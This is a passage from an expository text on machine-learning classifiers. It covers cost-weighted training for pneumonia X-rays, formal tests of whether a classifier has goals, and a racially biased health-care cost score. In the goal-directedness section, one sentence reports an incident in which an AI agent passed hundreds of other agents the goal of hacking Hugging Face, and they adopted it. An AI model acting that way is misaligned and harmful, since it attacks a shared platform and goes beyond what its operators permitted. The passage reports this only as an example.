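A developer still has to account for the costs. Autor and colleagues also tested the unweighted pneumonia networks without adjusting their scores, and these did worse than the weighted networks on the weighted loss. Elkan and other researchers had already doubted that it matters much whether the costs are applied during training or afterwards. Autor and colleagues believe they are the first to show that including the costs in training can be harmful.

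### Why weighted training did worse

The result seems more secure than the explanation, partly because a hospital with costs of 99 to 1 has no use for much of the learning that the weighted loss discourages. It will treat patients with a 10 per cent and a 90 per cent probability of pneumonia the same way, since both are far above its threshold of 1 per cent. If the weighted loss gives the network little incentive to tell these patients apart, the loss matches the hospital's preferences fairly well. For the explanation to hold, the missing learning would have to matter indirectly, perhaps because features that distinguish clear cases of pneumonia from doubtful ones also help to classify patients near the threshold.

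Another difficulty is that weighting doesn't weaken the incentive to learn everywhere. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a formula for the incentive's strength at each probability. For weights of 1.98 and 0.02, it implies that the incentive is weaker than in ordinary training when the probability is above 1 per cent, and stronger when it is below. Since only 0.3 per cent of the images show pneumonia, the probability must be below 1 per cent for most of them. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive is stronger at extreme probabilities, and say that weighted training could conceivably be best in settings where the early learning is very easy. But their network had to distinguish fifteen classes, so a two-class formula is only a rough guide to what happened.

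Another, simpler explanation is that estimates are often less precise when they weight some observations much more than others, because they depend on fewer observations. In CIFAR-10, where all ten classes are equally common, a 99-fold weight gives cats 92 per cent of the total weight, so the network learns mostly from a tenth of the photographs. Autor and colleagues reply that if this were the reason, ordinary training should have done better even without the adjustment to the scores. But unadjusted scores don't account for the hospital's costs, however much the network has learned, so they could do badly even if this explanation were correct.

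### Economic models of a learner

Three of the four economists had already studied how weights affect learning. In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) trained networks to separate pneumonia from everything else, using all 112,120 images in the collection. They gave pneumonia 70, 90 or 99 per cent of the weight, or ratios of about 2.3, 9 and 99 to 1. To reduce the effect of chance, they averaged the scores of 96 networks for each image. They then asked whether the results fit economists' models of people with limited attention.

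Caplin and colleagues first examined whether the networks chose their scores well. If a classifier chooses well, giving all the images with a certain score some other score won't lower its loss. They call this property loss calibration. The networks came very close to it, as their scores rose with the weights almost exactly as the formula predicts.

Caplin and colleagues tested two models of learning. In one, capacity-constrained learning, the classifier has a fixed set of things it can learn, and it learns whichever gives the lowest loss. This is close to the usual picture of machine learning. It implies that a network trained on a given loss should do at least as well on that loss as a network trained with other weights, because it could have learned whatever the other network did. But on the 99-to-1 loss, the networks trained at 99 to 1 had a loss of 0.01370, while those trained at 2.3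 to 1 had a loss of 0.01365 after adjustment. Caplin and colleagues rejected the model (p = 0.001), though the difference is less than half a per cent.

The model that fitted was costly learning, in which the classifier behaves as if learning carried a penalty that it weighs against the loss. It may therefore fail to learn something useful because the penalty is too large. If the model is right, reassigning what the networks learned in a cycle, so that each loss function gets the learning from another, shouldn't reduce the total loss, because the total penalty stays the same. The estimates satisfied this condition, but when Caplin and colleagues repeatedly resampled their data, it held in only 53 per cent of the samples. Costly learning is also more permissive than capacity-constrained learning, which it includes as a special case. It would be safer to say that the data didn't rule out costly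 learning than that they confirmed it.

Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) also recovered bounds on these prices, which they call pseudo-costs, in *Modeling Machine Learning*, the working-paper version of the study. If the pseudo-cost of what the networks learned at 99 to 1 is set to zero, the pseudo-cost is between about 0.00004 and 0.00010 units of loss at 9 to 1, and between 0.00007 and 0.00012 at 2.3 to 1. So the networks behaved as if they had chosen to learn less when pneumonia had more weight. Pseudo-costs need not correspond to electricity or computing time. They may reflect the developer's code, such as a rule about when to stop training.

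Unlike the observers in the previous section, these researchers set the costs of error themselves and inferred a cost of learning. The cost of learning is an as-if cost, in the same sense as the test strip's utilities. Autor and colleagues say that the network need not first form a probability and then choose a score, and they don't claim that the trained classifier is itself an optimiser. Their statement that "even the machine would prefer" to be trained differently refers to their finding that its loss would be lower.

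### How far the result generalises

Apart from the experiment with inverse frequencies, Autor and colleagues tested only one ratio of costs, 99 to 1, which is extreme. In *Roy Models Part 2* (Autor, 2026), a lecture on the paper, Autor presents an estimate by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu from 4.7 million chest X-ray cases in the American veterans' health system. They estimated that radiologists, on average, acted as if a missed case of pneumonia were 6.7 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weight, a probability of 10 per cent gives a score of 0.43 instead of 0.92, which leaves much more room for further learning to change the score.

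Caplin and colleagues' results suggest that weighting does little harm at such ratios. Networks trained on the 9-to-1 loss did less than 0.1 per cent worse on it than networks trained at 2.3 to 1. Autor and colleagues think the harm grows with the complexity of the task, because they found larger effects with many classes than Caplin and colleagues did with two. That may be right, but Caplin and colleagues also averaged 96 networks per image, while Autor and colleagues evaluated networks singly. If weighted training mainly makes the scores noisier, averaging would remove much of the harm. An experiment that varied the number of classes and the number of networks separately could settle this.

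Gans extends the argument from particular experiments to a general theorem for two classes. If weighting makes additional information less valuable to the training algorithm throughout, then a model trained without the costs is at least as good for every user, whatever that user's costs are, because a user can ignore a distinction that the model makes but can't recover one that it never learned. For weighted log loss, Gans shows that this condition holds only if neither weight is greater than 1. Developers often use larger weights, and then weighting could in principle lead the network to learn more. In the CIFAR-10 experiment the weight on cats was about 9, so the theorem wouldn't have guaranteed the result even if there had been only two classes.

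The theorem assumes that users apply the right threshold to the probabilities they receive. Gans adds that if a busy doctor finds this difficult, a classifier with the costs built into its training may lead to better decisions, even if it has learned less.

Kang and Mussmann (2026) provide independent evidence in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*. They gave each example its own cost, so that misjudging an online comment every reader considered toxic, for example, had a higher cost than misjudging one that readers disagreed about. They tried several ways of using these costs in training, on comments, photographs and health records, and found inconsistent benefits or none. This supports the view that developers can't count on weighting to help, but it is not evidence that weighting does harm. Using a different cost for each example is also a different problem from using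 a fixed cost ratio between two kinds of error.

*Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025), which appeared a month before the paper by Autor and colleagues, still recommends reweighting the training loss when errors have unequal costs, on the grounds that the reweighted loss stays consistent with minimising the total cost. This is an argument about choosing, in the sense used above, and it can be correct even if reweighting makes the network learn less. For a developer who can do either, the evidence favours training without the costs and applying them afterwards, which did at least as well on average in every experiment and leaves the threshold adjustable.

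### Whose costs the weights represent

Autor and colleagues say that the engineer's preferences could reflect those of the doctors who use the advice, the hospital that buys the system or the software company that employs the engineer. Their model has a single utility function, so it doesn't cover what happens when these parties disagree. According to Wachter (2026), in *Healthcare's Alignment Problem*, patients, clinicians, health systems, insurers and manufacturers have never fully agreed on what they want. A system could be externally aligned in Autor and colleagues' sense and still put the software company's interests ahead of the patients'.

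The weights may not represent anyone's view of the harm, either. No doctor or hospital supplied the 99 to 1 ratio. An earlier version of the pneumonia classifier used roughly this ratio because only about 1 per cent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and weighting a rare class more heavily is standard practice. A developer who uses these weights with a threshold of 0.5 treats a missed case as about 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

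A hospital that buys such a classifier can recover the probabilities by dividing the odds by 99, but only if the vendor discloses the weights. If the vendor doesn't, and the hospital's doctors share the 6.7-to-1 preferences of the veterans' radiologists, they would mistake the scores for probabilities and set the threshold at 13 per cent. But a 13 per cent score from this classifier means a probability of about 0.15 per cent, so the hospital would be acting as if a missed case were more than 660 times as bad as a false alarm, a ratio that neither the developer nor the doctors chose.

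## A thermostat, a mouse in a grid and a trained classifier: tests for having a goal

If neither the developer nor the doctors chose the ratio of 660 to 1, the preference might belong to the classifier. Whether a classifier can have a preference depends on what it takes to have a goal. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests, which give different results for a thermostat, a mouse looking for cheese and a trained classifier.

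### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume it will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

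Dennett thinks we can predict the behaviour of people almost all the time, and of most animals and some machines, by attributing beliefs to them. For example, we can predict that a chess computer won't take your knight, because it "knows" that it would later lose a rook, or that a thermostat will turn off the boiler once it "comes to believe the room has reached the desired temperature". In his view, any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way literally has beliefs. Whether it has them is an objective matter, but we can find out only by trying the strategy and seeing how well it works.

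The X-ray classifier flags every score above its threshold, so we can predict that it will flag a certain patient just as easily from the design stance as by saying that it wants to find pneumonia and believes that she has it. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a condition that would exclude simple cases like this. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different sensations, and no single physiological explanation covers just those behaviours, so saying that it wants food identifies a pattern we would otherwise miss. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so we miss nothing by describing only the mechanism.

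It is harder to say whether a classifier has a goal. Comparing a score with a threshold is as simple as what a thermostat does, but a network with 121 layers computes the score, and nobody can briefly describe in mechanical terms what the high-scoring images have in common. "They look like pneumonia" may be the best short description available. That is a reason to credit the classifier with something like beliefs, but a weaker reason to credit it with wants, since it only outputs scores.

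### Internal states and learning

Other philosophers think that a goal must correspond to something inside the system, and that predictive success isn't enough. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from a theory of this kind by Fred Dretske. On this theory, an agent must have an internal state that correlates with some feature of its environment, and it must have learned to behave in a certain way in that state because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets qualifies because its visual system enters a particular state when a red pellet is in view, and pecking in that state has got it food. A thermostat has an internal state that tracks the temperature, but it isn't an agent, because the manufacturer connected that state to the switch and the thermostat learned nothing. Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should matter if evolution or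 design can produce the same arrangement.

Butlin objects that Dretske's theory is too broad. AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training it develops internal patterns that correlate with pandas, for example, and learns to output "panda" in response to them. It meets Dretske's conditions, but Butlin thinks it has a function without pursuing a goal, like a heart, which isn't an agent.

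Butlin therefore also requires that the system be able to produce an output because of what that output makes possible later. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, can lead to such behaviour. A program that learned to play Atari games this way could choose a move that scored nothing immediately but led to higher scores later. AlexNet couldn't learn to do this, because its training compares each answer with the correct answer for the same image and ignores whatever comes next. A bank's fraud classifier does affect later payments, since a customer whose payment the bank refuses may try again with a smaller sum. On Butlin's account, these effects matter only if the training method is sensitive to them.

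If goals are internal, it should be possible to find them by looking inside. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small classifiers, each on one of two tasks. They then trained another classifier to tell from the weights which task each one had learned, and it did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in the weights, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. This conclusion seems too strong, because running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned. The information must therefore be in the weights, even if it is hard to extract.

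### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese on its left or its right equally often. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. To calculate its MEG, we first suppose a utility function, say +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A perfectly rational mouse with these utilities would always reach the cheese, but a mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of success that the mouse could have. For each level they take the most random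 behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. When there is only one decision, this behaviour has the form

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,E[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,E[U \mid d',s]}},$$

where $s$ is the position of the cheese, $d$ is the direction the mouse takes, and $\beta$ is how strongly the goal governs its behaviour. If $\beta$ is 0, the mouse chooses at random. If $\beta$ is large, it almost always goes towards the cheese.

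Next, we choose the $\beta$ that best predicts what the mouse does. The formula implies that the odds of moving towards the cheese are $e^{2\beta}$. The real odds are 4 to 1, so the best $\beta$ is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Finally, we compare the average logarithm of the probability that this prediction gave to the mouse's actual moves with the same figure for a coin toss:

$$(0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

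With base-2 logarithms, the score is 0.28 bits. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 1 bit, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moved at random would score 0. A thermostat that always chose correctly between heating and not heating would also score 1 bit per choice. A system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect.

The score also depends on how difficult the goal is, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that a system was aiming for it. MacDermott and colleagues calculated the score for programs that moved optimally through a grid with a cliff along one edge. It was 37.8 when the target was a single square, and between 16.8 and 21.4 when the target covered two to four squares.

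### The score of a classifier

The same calculation works for a classifier with two classes, with the true class in place of the cheese's position and the label in place of the mouse's move. Suppose that each input settles the class, so that no image is truly ambiguous, and that a correct label is worth +1 and a wrong one −1. If the classifier is right in a share $a$ of cases, the best prediction gives a probability of $a$ to the correct label, and the score in bits is

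$$\text{MEG} = 1 - H(a), \qquad H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

$H(a)$ is the entropy, which measures how uncertain we remain about whether the next label will be correct. At 90 per cent accuracy, $H$ is 0.47 and the score is 0.53 bits.

| Accuracy | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% or 40% | 0.03 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.28 |
| 90% or 10% | 0.53 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.92 |
| 100% or 0% | 1 |

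A classifier that is right only 10 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 bits, and one that is always wrong scores the maximum, because a system can only get every case wrong if it can tell the classes apart. If a technician accidentally swaps the two class names, a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy prints "healthy" where it would have printed "pneumonia", and vice versa. Its accuracy falls to 10 per cent, but its labels are as predictable as before. The best $\beta$ is now negative, as it would be for a system that was trying to give wrong answers.

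MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because the score is meant to reflect how unlikely the system's performance is to be an accident. They mention that one could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance. A hospital would need to know the sign, because a classifier could score highly on MEG and still work against what the hospital wants.

We can also use MEG to compare utility functions. Suppose half the patients are ill, and a classifier labels 99 per cent of the ill patients correctly but only 60 per cent of the healthy ones. Its score is 0.27 bits if we assume that all errors are equally bad, and 0.47 bits if we assume that a miss is about 11 times as bad as a false alarm, so the second utility function predicts the labels better. A hospital with those preferences could say that the classifier acts as if it shared them. But healthy lungs may be harder to recognise,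 in which case the classifier's errors would look like a preference even though they only reflect what it failed to learn.

### The causal test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that counts a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

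Their main example is also a mouse, which can go left or right on ice and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. If an experimenter reverses these odds and the mouse learns to go left, it passes the test. The same method can distinguish a goal from a means. If the mouse adapts to changes in the ice while its position affects whether it gets the cheese, but stops adapting when the experimenter removes that connection, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

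A thermostat fails the test for having a goal because it would still switch the device on in a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. Similarly, they count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the program it produces, because the program's behaviour no longer adapts once training is over.

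For a medical classifier, we also have to specify which effects of its labels have changed. The developer might change the loss function, or flagged patients might start to receive a treatment that harms them while the training images, their labels and the loss function stay the same.

| System | If the loss function changes | If flagging starts to harm patients |
|---|---|---|
| Trained, fixed classifier | gives the same labels | gives the same labels |
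| Training process | produces a different classifier | produces the same classifier |
| Engineers who retrain it | produce a different classifier | can change the data, loss or threshold |

The fixed classifier fails in both cases. The training process passes, but only with respect to the loss. Only the engineers can pass with respect to patients' health, and only if somebody tells them about the harm and they care enough to act on it.

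Automatic retraining complicates this because it can make a system adapt to its own influence on people, even if its designers meant to prevent that. Kenton and colleagues discuss a system that recommends content according to how many clicks it predicts. If a model trained on past users makes the predictions, a change in how recommendations influence people will change the data, then the model and eventually the recommendations. A bank that automatically retrained its fraud classifier every month on customers' later behaviour might create a similar system without intending to.

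Even a fixed program can respond to changed consequences if they are among its inputs. Suppose the inspection device from the first section reads the current loss on a failed component from the manufacturer's accounts. If the loss falls from 11 dollars to 1 dollar, the device raises its threshold from 1/12 to 1/2. Whether it passes the test depends on whether we treat the loss as an ordinary input or as part of the mechanism that connects actions to outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues criticise the test for leaving this open. They describe essentially the same mouse in two ways, and only one description contains an agent according to Kenton and colleagues' method. Under either description of the device, it responds to the manufacturer's costs.

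### The triviality objection

Any test based on behaviour has the problem that some utility function will fit whatever a system does. For example, if a classifier misreads one X-ray in ten, a utility function that gives 1 for whichever label the classifier outputs and 0 for the other makes all its labels optimal, including the mistakes.

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves a general version of this. For any deterministic behaviour, some combination of goals and beliefs makes it the only optimal behaviour. For instance, we can always suppose that the system believes it will lose all chance of success if it ever acts differently. Unlike the representation theorems discussed earlier, which start from a person's preferences, this result requires only behaviour, so it applies even to a thermostat with a jammed switch. McGregor and colleagues suspect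 that such explanations are rarely if ever useful. For example, saying that the thermostat wants its switch to stay where it is adds nothing to saying that the switch is jammed.

One way to avoid trivial goals is to restrict which variables the utility function can depend on, and MacDermott and colleagues exclude the system's own actions. If the function can depend only on whether a label is correct, the only possible preferences are to be right, to be wrong, or not to care. A classifier with an accuracy of 90 per cent then can't score above 0.53 bits. But if the function can also depend on the image, it can reward errors on exactly the images the classifier gets wrong, and the score rises to 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the choice of variables.

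Another way is to penalise complicated goals. Orseau and colleagues earlier proposed counting a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described much more briefly by assuming it has a goal. Kenton and colleagues reply that this can't work for a single yes-or-no decision, because its description is already very short.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) instead look for behaviour that would be nearly optimal if rewards came in only a few situations. A system usually has to plan several steps ahead to reach such rewards. They generated 10,000 small artificial environments and trained a classifier to distinguish behaviour that was optimal for some reward from random behaviour. The most useful clue was that systems behaving randomly stayed where they were more often. This approach is of little use for an X-ray classifier, which labels each image separately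 and has no later steps to plan for.

### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. One reason is that we can describe a goal more or less specifically. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or simply not to be hungry, and all three goals predict the same moves in the grid. Another is that a goal can lie partly outside the system. A mouse that has only learned to look for something yellow may still be looking for cheese. They also point out that the calculations become intractable when several agents respond to each other, as when two mice compete for the same cheese. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures how well a modelling framework fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

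*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) defends the related view that whether something is an agent depends on arbitrary choices, such as where to draw the boundary between the system and its environment. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are weak. In a grid without cheese, the mouse's score would be zero, as they admit in a footnote. This undermines their claim that the definition behind MEG is too permissive because wandering at random in such a grid is indistinguishable from looking for cheese. Their argument about how specifically to describe a goal is much better, and it applies to the X-ray classifier. A computer program produced the classifier's training labels, so "find pneumonia" and "find whatever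 the labelling program calls pneumonia" predict the same behaviour wherever that program was right.

A hospital could test the classifier on images that the labelling program got wrong and see which description fits better. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments like this can in principle identify a system's goal, but only under strong assumptions, such as that the system maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments. In practice, they can rule out only some descriptions.

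This makes the scores relative, but not arbitrary in the way that Rajcic and Søgaard's title suggests. People who agree on the variables and the utility function will all get 0.53 bits for the same classifier, just as people who agree on a reference point measure the same speed. The calculation doesn't determine which variables to use, and a vendor and a hospital may have different interests in that choice. A vendor could report how well "match the labels" predicts the classifier's behaviour when the hospital needs to know how well "find pneumonia" predicts it.

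### Training objectives and goals

The training algorithm computes a classifier's loss, but nothing computes it once the classifier is in use, although people often say that the classifier tries to minimise it. Usually nothing could, because computing the loss requires a new patient's true class, which is what the hospital is trying to find out. *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, a post about reinforcement learning, recommends calling a trained network a "policy", because calling it an "agent" prejudges what training has produced.

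We can't infer the loss from the labels a classifier assigns either. If two networks have learned to detect the same things, a network trained in the ordinary way, with a threshold of 1 per cent, flags the same patients as a network trained with 99-to-1 weights, with a threshold of 50 per cent. If each network's goal were its training loss, the two would have different goals but behave identically.

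Training might still produce a system with goals, which need not match the loss. *Math for AI safety* (2026) rejects the old objection that software can't have goals and that any goal belongs to the human operator. It describes an incident in July 2026 in which an AI agent supplied hundreds of others with the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and they adopted it. The intentional stance is useful for predicting systems like these, which act independently over many steps, whereas the X-ray classifier only outputs fifteen scores for an image.

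Having the goal of minimizing its loss wouldn't necessarily make a classifier more useful to its deployer. A network that matched every label in the X-ray collection would have the lowest possible loss, but would also reproduce every mistake the labelling program made.

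## A health-care risk score that predicted spending instead of need

A classifier can serve its deployer badly even if every training label is correct, because the labels may record something other than what the deployer cares about. American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial scores to help decide who gets them. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used score that predicted how much a patient's care would cost. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

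### Equal scores, unequal illness

The score predicted a patient's total medical spending over the next year from a year of insurance claims. Its inputs included diagnoses, prescriptions and past costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th percentile, it sent the patient's doctor background information and a prompt to consider enrolment.

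Obermeyer and colleagues obtained risk scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all of them insured. They linked the scores to claims and medical records, so they could see how much each patient's later care cost and how ill the patient was.

The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost 5,147 dollars the following year and White patients 4,995 dollars. In the top 5 per cent, the figures were 35,541 and 34,059 dollars. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Based on earlier medical studies, Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30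 per cent difference in mortality.

Both findings can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The paper discusses possible reasons, including difficulty with transport or childcare, distrust of the health-care system, and discrimination. Whatever the reason, if one of two equally ill patients will cost less, an accurate prediction of cost gives that patient the lower score. Better predictions of spending therefore wouldn't have closed the gap. A lower threshold would have admitted more patients in the same order, and weighting errors differently in training would only have changed how much each error in predicting spending counted.

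### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without this gap. They replaced White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. A real score could hardly produce this increase, although the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of remedying the disparity. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a score has to predict, and it never replaced a healthy White patient with a sicker White one.

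Their experiments with other labels give a more realistic estimate. They trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients each model ranked highest. "Avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs in top group | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
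|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The models differed much less in how well they predicted each outcome, so a developer who compared only their accuracy would have seen little sign of this difference.

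Doctors had a say in who enrolled, so they could in principle have corrected the selection. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black, compared with the 18.3 per cent expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83). If the programme had enrolled the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each level of the score, 26.9 per cent would have been Black.

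The researchers contacted the score's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. In that data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An index that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. The researchers and the manufacturer hoped to include such improvements in a later version.

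### What a label leaves out

Health systems want to enrol the patients who will benefit most from extra care. Benefit is hard to predict, so they assume that the patients with the greatest need will benefit most, and the manufacturer used cost to measure need. The number of chronic conditions is also only a substitute for benefit, since someone with five stable conditions may gain less from a nurse's attention than someone with one uncontrolled condition.

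Economists use the term "omitted payoff" for a goal that the label leaves out. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem in a 2018 study of bail that compared judges' decisions with a classifier's predictions of whether defendants would fail to appear in court. A judge who detains someone with a low predicted risk may have misjudged that risk, or may be worried about violence, which the label doesn't record. The researchers therefore also checked how the classifier's choices would affect other outcomes, including violent crime.

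Changing the label can leave out a different payoff. A health system that selects patients by their chronic conditions instead of their costs is less able to find expensive patients, since the top group's share of all costs falls from 16.5 to 12.1 per cent. An index of health and cost can include both goals, but somebody has to decide how much weight to give each.

A classifier can also predict its label well by relying on a shortcut, a feature that merely tends to accompany the label. In the public collection of X-rays that Autor and colleagues used, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported in 2020 that a classifier trained on these images did much worse on patients without a drain, who are still waiting for a diagnosis.

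*The Label Is Not the Disease* (Jeong, Anand and colleagues, 2026) mentions a similar problem with a model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model performed much worse on data from before treatment began, so part of its accuracy came from signs that clinicians had already recognised the illness.

Jeong and colleagues measured the effect of a poor label using data from 186,449 volunteers in UK Biobank, a research project that tested everyone's blood at enrolment, whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Of those whose blood values indicated anaemia, 62 per cent had no record of it. The researchers trained some models on recorded diagnoses and others on the blood tests, then used each model to select for testing a tenth of the people without a recorded diagnosis. The models trained on records found 23 to 29 per cent fewer people with abnormal values for diabetes, kidney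 disease or anaemia than the models trained on blood tests.

For anaemia, they compared four training labels. The model that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at detecting anaemia in the blood tests, so a developer who chose a model by how well it predicted those diagnoses would have picked the wrong one. The direction of the bias also varied. Doctors had recorded anaemia more often in non-white and deprived participants than in others, so a developer can't assume that a diagnosis label will always understate illness in disadvantaged groups.

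### Such scores in 2025 and 2026

Obermeyer and colleagues' figures describe one hospital's patients more than a decade ago, and today's scores may do better or worse. But Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, still call predicting costs a common strategy for choosing patients for these programmes. *Patient foundation model for risk stratification in low-risk overweight patients* (2026) evaluates a new model partly by the share of total cost its highest-ranked patients account for, and describes this as a common measure in insurers' risk modelling. The measure is sensible for an insurer planning its budget, but using the same ranking to decide who gets care is a problem.

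Researchers have also looked for ways to catch the problem before deployment. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares candidate labels in the health-care cost data and reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3 per cent of the total, is enough for its method to identify the least biased one. According to *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, the cost label would have passed a conventional validity check, because cost is a reliable and well-measured indicator of how much care people use. An evaluator would have had to ask whether cost was an acceptable substitute for need among people with unequal access to care.

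### Whose utilities the score served

Someone who inferred the health system's preferences from the selections alone would conclude that it considered a White patient with 3.8 chronic conditions as needy as a Black patient with 4.8. These are as-if utilities, and there is little reason to think that anyone at the hospital or the manufacturer held them. The manufacturer's willingness to change the label suggests that it did not.

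The obvious candidate is whoever paid for the care. The patients in the study were in risk-based contracts, which typically make a health system bear part of the loss if care costs more than expected. Obermeyer and colleagues call total cost a reasonable label in this respect, since the programme was partly meant to reduce costs. But care management programmes save money mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A health system that wanted only to save money should therefore have predicted avoidable costs. The model trained on total costs found 18.7 per cent of these, compared with 21.5 per cent for the model trained on avoidable costs. These figures don't measure how much the programme would have saved, but total cost looks like the wrong label even for a deployer with purely financial aims.

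The manufacturer had its own reasons to predict total costs. Insurance claims record these costs for every patient, and the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used scores by how accurately they predicted cost. Doing well in this comparison may have made a score easier to sell.

So the score partly served the payer's interest in costs and the manufacturer's interest in a convenient label. But it probably didn't serve the preferences anyone would have about who should receive extra care after seeing whom it selected and whom it left out.

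### The modeller and the decision-maker

In Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2024), in *On prediction-modelers and decision-makers*, the prediction-modeller builds the model and the decision-maker uses it to decide about people. Their aims often differ, since a modeller typically wants accurate predictions, while a bank manager using them wants profitable loans. Each owes the other certain information:

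| Situation | The decision-maker provides | The modeller provides |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker considers only its own utility | the outcome to predict | a model giving probabilities, its performance, and a way to calibrate its scores |
| Decision-maker also wants fairness between groups | the outcome to predict and the groups to compare | the above, with calibration for each group and the distribution of probabilities within each group |

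Scantamburlo and colleagues hold the decision-maker ultimately responsible for fair decisions, but add that the decision-maker can't ensure fairness without information from the modeller. They also argue that only a system that uses a prediction to make decisions can be unfair, not the prediction by itself. The cost score fits this view fairly well, since a finance department could have used it to forecast next year's spending without wronging anyone.

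But the exchange of information in the table would not have exposed the problem. If the decision-maker had named cost as the outcome and race as the attribute to compare, the manufacturer could have supplied calibration figures for Black and White patients that looked reassuring. The exchange works only if the decision-maker names the right outcome at the start. The manufacturer of an off-the-shelf score has usually chosen the outcome already, so the hospital's main chance to choose it is when deciding whether to buy the score.

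The hospital could have discovered the problem, because the researchers found it in the hospital's own records. The manufacturer could confirm it with its own data once someone asked. How much blame each deserves depends on what it could have expected and what checking would have cost. The formal models in the next section are attempts to measure this blame.

### Training for social welfare

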